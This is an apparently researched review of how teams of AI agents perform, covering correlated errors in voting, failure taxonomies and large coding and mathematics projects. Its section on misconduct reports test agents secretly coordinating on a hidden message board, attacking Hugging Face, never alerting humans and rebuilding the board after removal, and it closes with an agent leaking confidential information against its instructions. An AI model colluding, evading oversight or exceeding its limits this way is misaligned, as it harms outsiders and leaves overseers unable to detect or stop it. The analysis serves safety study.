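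Splitting the task into single steps is essential. If each agent did many steps before the vote, its whole sequence of moves would have to match another agent's, and long sequences are seldom entirely correct. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-step task with a 1% error rate per step would cost about twice as much if each agent did 100 steps instead of one, and more than 10,000 times as much if each did 1,000.

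The method suits tasks that divide into steps small enough for an agent to usually get right, with answers short enough for a program to compare. Each agent must also be able to work from a brief description of the current state. Many clerical procedures might meet these conditions. Research or design work often does not, because nobody knows the steps in advance and two good answers may look different. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, which includes finding the strategy. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which agents also propose and vote on ways to divide the problem.

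Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, not just on average. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that as the number of votes on a question grows, the result converges on the most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that at one step in a million, agents choose the same wrong move 60% of the time. If a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong move wins that step 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%.

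Meyerson and colleagues found few signs of such steps. When they ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Very long answers, which MAKER discards, were one source of error. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

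### Different models make the same mistakes

When a model moves disks by a stated rule, its errors are mostly random slips that differ from one attempt to the next. Harder questions also produce misconceptions, which recur across attempts. Using models from several companies doesn't fully solve this, because their errors overlap too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.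 Some of this agreement is expected, because a wrong answer can be tempting to anyone, but it makes a vote less reliable whatever its cause.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the right answer was often outvoted.

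A standard way to measure the loss is to ask how many independent voters would give an equally stable average. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then *n* voters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of only 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) notes, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty of them were worth 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 0.77, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters.

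*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the same thing for models judging which of two responses was better. The table shows results on 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
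| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If the three judges from different companies had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was little more than one percentage point more accurate than the judges' average. Weaker judges added more independent evidence but also more errors, so all eleven together did worse than the best three. On a second set of questions, about safety, the same three averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

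### How far correlation limits voting

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how good a correlated majority can ever become. In their model, an agent's judgement of a case is the sum of a part that all agents share and a part of its own, and the agent errs if the sum falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. With enough voters, the individual parts cancel out. The majority then errs whenever the shared part alone is bad enough. If each agent is right with probability *p*, and ρ now stands for the correlation between these underlying judgements, even an infinitely large majority errs with probability

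Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

| Correlation of judgements | Error of an infinite majority, agents 80% accurate | Error of an infinite majority, agents 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 4.1% |

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. Open models from different families had an average correlation of just under 0.6. Repeated answers from one model usually had a correlation close to 1, so asking the same model three times and taking the majority hardly reduced its errors.

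Correlated errors also weaken the protection of a strict rule. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a proposal, and each wrongly approves a quarter of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, all five would approve a bad proposal 0.1% of the time. In Li and Hai's model with a correlation of 0.6, they would do so about 5% of the time, some fifty times as often as a developer who assumed independence would expect.

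Groups can still gain by choosing the threshold well. Li and Hai estimated error rates on half of their cases and used them to choose how many approvals a committee should require in the other half, given the relative harm of accepting a bad case and rejecting a good one. Even when they assumed that errors were independent, this cut the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for the measured correlations cut it by another 3% of the original loss.

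No voting threshold helps when every voter is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. Any method that picks one of the models' answers can therefore be right on at most 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted a joint failure rate of only 2.3%, so low pairwise correlations can hide how often a whole group fails together. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. If the failures are real, adding more voters of the same kind cannot correct them, and the group would need a check that does not depend on the models' opinions, such as a proof checker or a test that runs the program.

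## Records of agent teams in use

Records of real projects cover longer work and larger teams than most experiments, including one team of about 10,000 agents. But they rarely have a comparison group, so a success doesn't show whether a single agent or a smaller team could have done the same. They also don't give a reliable total of projects, because companies publicise their best results, some failures become known only because they harm outsiders, and nobody counts the rest.

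*MAESTRO* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Language models that judged the failed runs could also disagree about the cause, even when given the same information.

Ordinary businesses have produced few records so far. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They found that by mid-2026 organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding software in which a lead agent assigns subtasks. Some customer-service systems also passed requests from one agent to another. They usually handed over the whole request, and only one agent worked at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

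### Logs of failed runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,642 recorded runs of seven frameworks for building agent teams. Experts first studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups. A language model then helped label the larger collection.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Unclear roles, ignored instructions, no rule for when to stop |
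| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, drifting off the task |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving faulty output |

To test whether the categories were clear, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 between people and 0.77 for the language model. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, these values correspond to 94% and about 89%.

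The percentages are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often teams fail, but they suggest that many failures begin before the agents exchange a message. If a role description is unclear, running the team again may repeat the problem because the description hasn't changed. The models were from the older generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and the tasks were benchmarks, not customers' work. Newer models could have a different mix of failures.

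Logs of failed runs also can't show which faults caused the failures, because successful runs may contain the same faults. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to failed and successful runs with newer models. The biggest difference was in how often an agent approved faulty output, which happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs failed, 83% of the Gemini runs with this fault would be failures, but only 65% of the GPT-OSS runs with it would be.

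*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) combines 27 papers on agent failures. Only two of them are mainly about coordination between agents, and the paper's discussion of teams relies largely on Cemri and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence on that subject. It adds more on long tasks, where an agent that has built on a mistake seldom notices it and goes back.

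Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that this lack of recovery makes the chance of an error-free run fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. But recovery matters only after an error, so a faster fall would need another cause, such as an error rate that rises during the task.

They also use a travel-planning test with many simultaneous constraints to show how much outside checks can help. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time, a later reasoning model about 10%, and the best combination of models with formal checking software about 65%. More generally, they found that adding agents, tools or computation had uneven results, while changes aimed at a known fault were more likely to help.

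### How misconduct spread between agents

In 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another through a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

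If there were at least 20,000 agents in total, no more than 6% took part in the message board. That was still enough to do serious harm, because preventing such an attack requires every agent to refrain from starting one. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one did so would be 86%.

Anderson reviewed the incident for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. Agents also used techniques that others had shared, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent made them more willing to defer to others.

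It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined were therefore not a random sample, and some might have misbehaved without encouragement.

The same selection may help explain why none of the agents alerted a human. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that agents considered notifying humans in only six of 1,300 transcripts, and never did. One report might have been enough, so a large group should have made detection more likely if its members acted independently. If each transcript had an independent 1% chance of containing a report, the chance of no reports would be about two in a million. The agents must have been very unlikely to report, or their decisions must have been closely related. A developer therefore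 can't assume that at least one of a thousand copies of a model will report a problem.

Anderson describes two ways many agents could turn to misconduct together. One agent can persuade another, or all of them can react to the same feature of a shared environment, such as a website or a company's code. Restricting messages between agents would help against persuasion but not against a shared trigger. Anderson therefore recommends that a monitoring system use a different model from the agents it watches, preferably one from a different family. He also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of misconduct between agents was easy to limit, though he suspects realistic spread is hard to simulate.

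The agents' organisation survived the loss of individual members. When the agent that had created the message board was running out of computing budget, it passed its work to a successor. OpenAI later cleared the board without noticing what it was, and agents eventually set it up again. This redundancy makes a useful team more reliable, but it also makes a harmful team harder to stop.

These events are poor evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off monitoring for the tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse cybersecurity requests. But the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across runs that were meant to be separate. In another case, a hacking group divided its work among Claude agents so that no single part looked harmful. Checking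 each agent separately can miss harm that appears only when the agents' work is combined.

### How 10,000 agents solved a famous problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in finite time, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

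OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work. Agents could exchange messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others looked for a case where it breaks down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result as a starting point.

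OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents that received this guidance found the solution roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

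This division of labour made most individual failures harmless. The search needed only one group to succeed, so an agent or even a whole group could follow a bad idea without spoiling the others' work. But one false step could invalidate the proof itself, and the Lean check provided the reliability it needed.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If the group of 10,000 had sent them all, each agent would have averaged about three an hour. A team that large could therefore operate without every agent consulting every other one.

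It also cost "millions of dollars", OpenAI executives said, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Navier–Stokes accounted for a little under half of that output.

The result doesn't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI used a model far more capable than GPT-6 Astra, switched to a version with further training during the work, and did not report how a smaller team would have done. It started the project after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, which may have affected how much effort it was willing to put in.

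### Large coding projects

Software projects provide some of the missing comparisons, because developers often change how a team works partway through. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000.

At first the compiler failed many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Progress stopped when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one huge test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

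Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, so different agents could find different bugs. The agents eventually got the whole system to compile, although they needed another method for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

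The model and the goal stayed the same, so the comparison is good evidence that dividing the work mattered. It also shows that whether a task can be divided may depend on the test. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, and he warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the check is nearly perfect. Even so, new features frequently broke old ones, and the finished compiler could not fully replace an existing one.

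Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes larger projects at Cursor, a company that makes coding software. Cursor's first teams of agents had no leader. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task. Some kept the lock too long or failed while holding it, and twenty agents did only the work of two or three.

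Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered only one task. An agent that forgot to release a lock would block only that task, whereas at Cursor it could hold up the whole team. This probably explains much of why locks worked for Carlini and failed at Cursor.

Replacing the locks made Cursor's system more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out without coordinating with one another. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. With this structure, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. An extra agent to control quality and resolve conflicts had caused more delays than it prevented, so Cursor removed it.

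Cursor later ran even larger teams, and one of its engineers told Willison that about 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the agents' output as almost entirely runnable, though he expected imperfections. R&D World notes that the browser had many bugs and relied on existing components, although Cursor described it as built from scratch.

According to the blog akillness's summary of Lin's post, requiring every change to be correct slowed the team down. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady error rate and repaired the code periodically. The team made about 1,000 changes an hour, so a 1% error rate would produce about ten faulty ones. If the whole team had to stop for each, it would stop every six minutes on average.

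### What the successes have in common

The table compares the three projects.

| Project | How the work was divided | How errors came to light | If one agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | Different versions and approaches | Lean checked the proof | Others could still find a solution |
| Compiler | Separate tests or files | Tests and comparison with GCC | Another agent could fix the same bug |
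| Web browser | Tasks created by planners | Compiling and running the code | The error could wait for a later repair |

In each case, most agents could work without waiting for all the others, and software could reveal at least some of their mistakes. The same was true of Anthropic's 45-agent search for security flaws and the stepwise voting that solved the Towers of Hanoi. Cursor has since used its teams to fix security flaws, extend software tests and generate training data, all tasks that divide easily into separate pieces.

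The checks differ greatly in strength. Lean can verify a whole proof, but a browser that displays a few pages correctly may still fail on many others. This helps explain why a large team could produce a correct proof while the coding teams produced working software that still had many faults.

The pattern could partly reflect which projects companies choose to attempt and publish. Teams may have failed at many other tasks that were just as easy to divide and check. The changes during the coding projects are stronger evidence than the list of successes, because the same team did badly when its members blocked each other and better when they could work separately.

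### Agents from different organisations

Each of those projects had one operator who could change the prompts, replace agents and inspect all the work. Reid and colleagues examine what happens without such an operator. They distinguish three settings by how much control the parties share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations agree on common rules, but none can change the others' agents. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In all three settings, a company can correct a fault it finds in its own agent. It may have to rely on a contract to get a supplier's agent fixed, and there may be nobody it can ask to fix a stranger's agent.

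Some methods for managing people still apply. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions it needs, keeping records, and preventing any single agent from both proposing and approving an important action. But dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent, and its identity may last only for one task. Failures can also spread faster than people can intervene. Reid and colleagues therefore want an identifiable person or organisation to be answerable for each agent.

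When different organisations own the agents, it is also harder to find the cause of a failure. Each organisation may have only part of the record, and some failures come from interactions in which no agent was clearly at fault. Random audits can sustain cooperation in large groups, but the organisations would have to agree on who may inspect their logs.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 simulated runs in which each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had private files, tools and instructions. The agents' interests were aligned in some scenarios and opposed in others. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

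Agents often failed to contact the others unless their instructions specified who held the missing information. Some reported that a document had not been provided, although an agent they had never contacted had it. Lead agents often submitted their work before replies arrived, especially in larger teams.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They conclude that a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the rules of the exchange include a check. If a task needs correct facts from several fallible members, the system can be even less reliable than that, because their separate errors compound.

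Software did much of the labelling, so some failures may have gone unnoticed. Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claims about how often each kind of failure occurs. But their examples show that well-designed rules can compensate for unreliable agents. An automatic comparison caught a mismatch that the agents might have accepted, and an auction that always accepted the highest authorised bid kept deceptive bidders from winning.

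Such rules protect only what they check. In one dispute over a service failure, the customer's and supplier's agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had violated its instructions by revealing confidential information about the cause of the failure.
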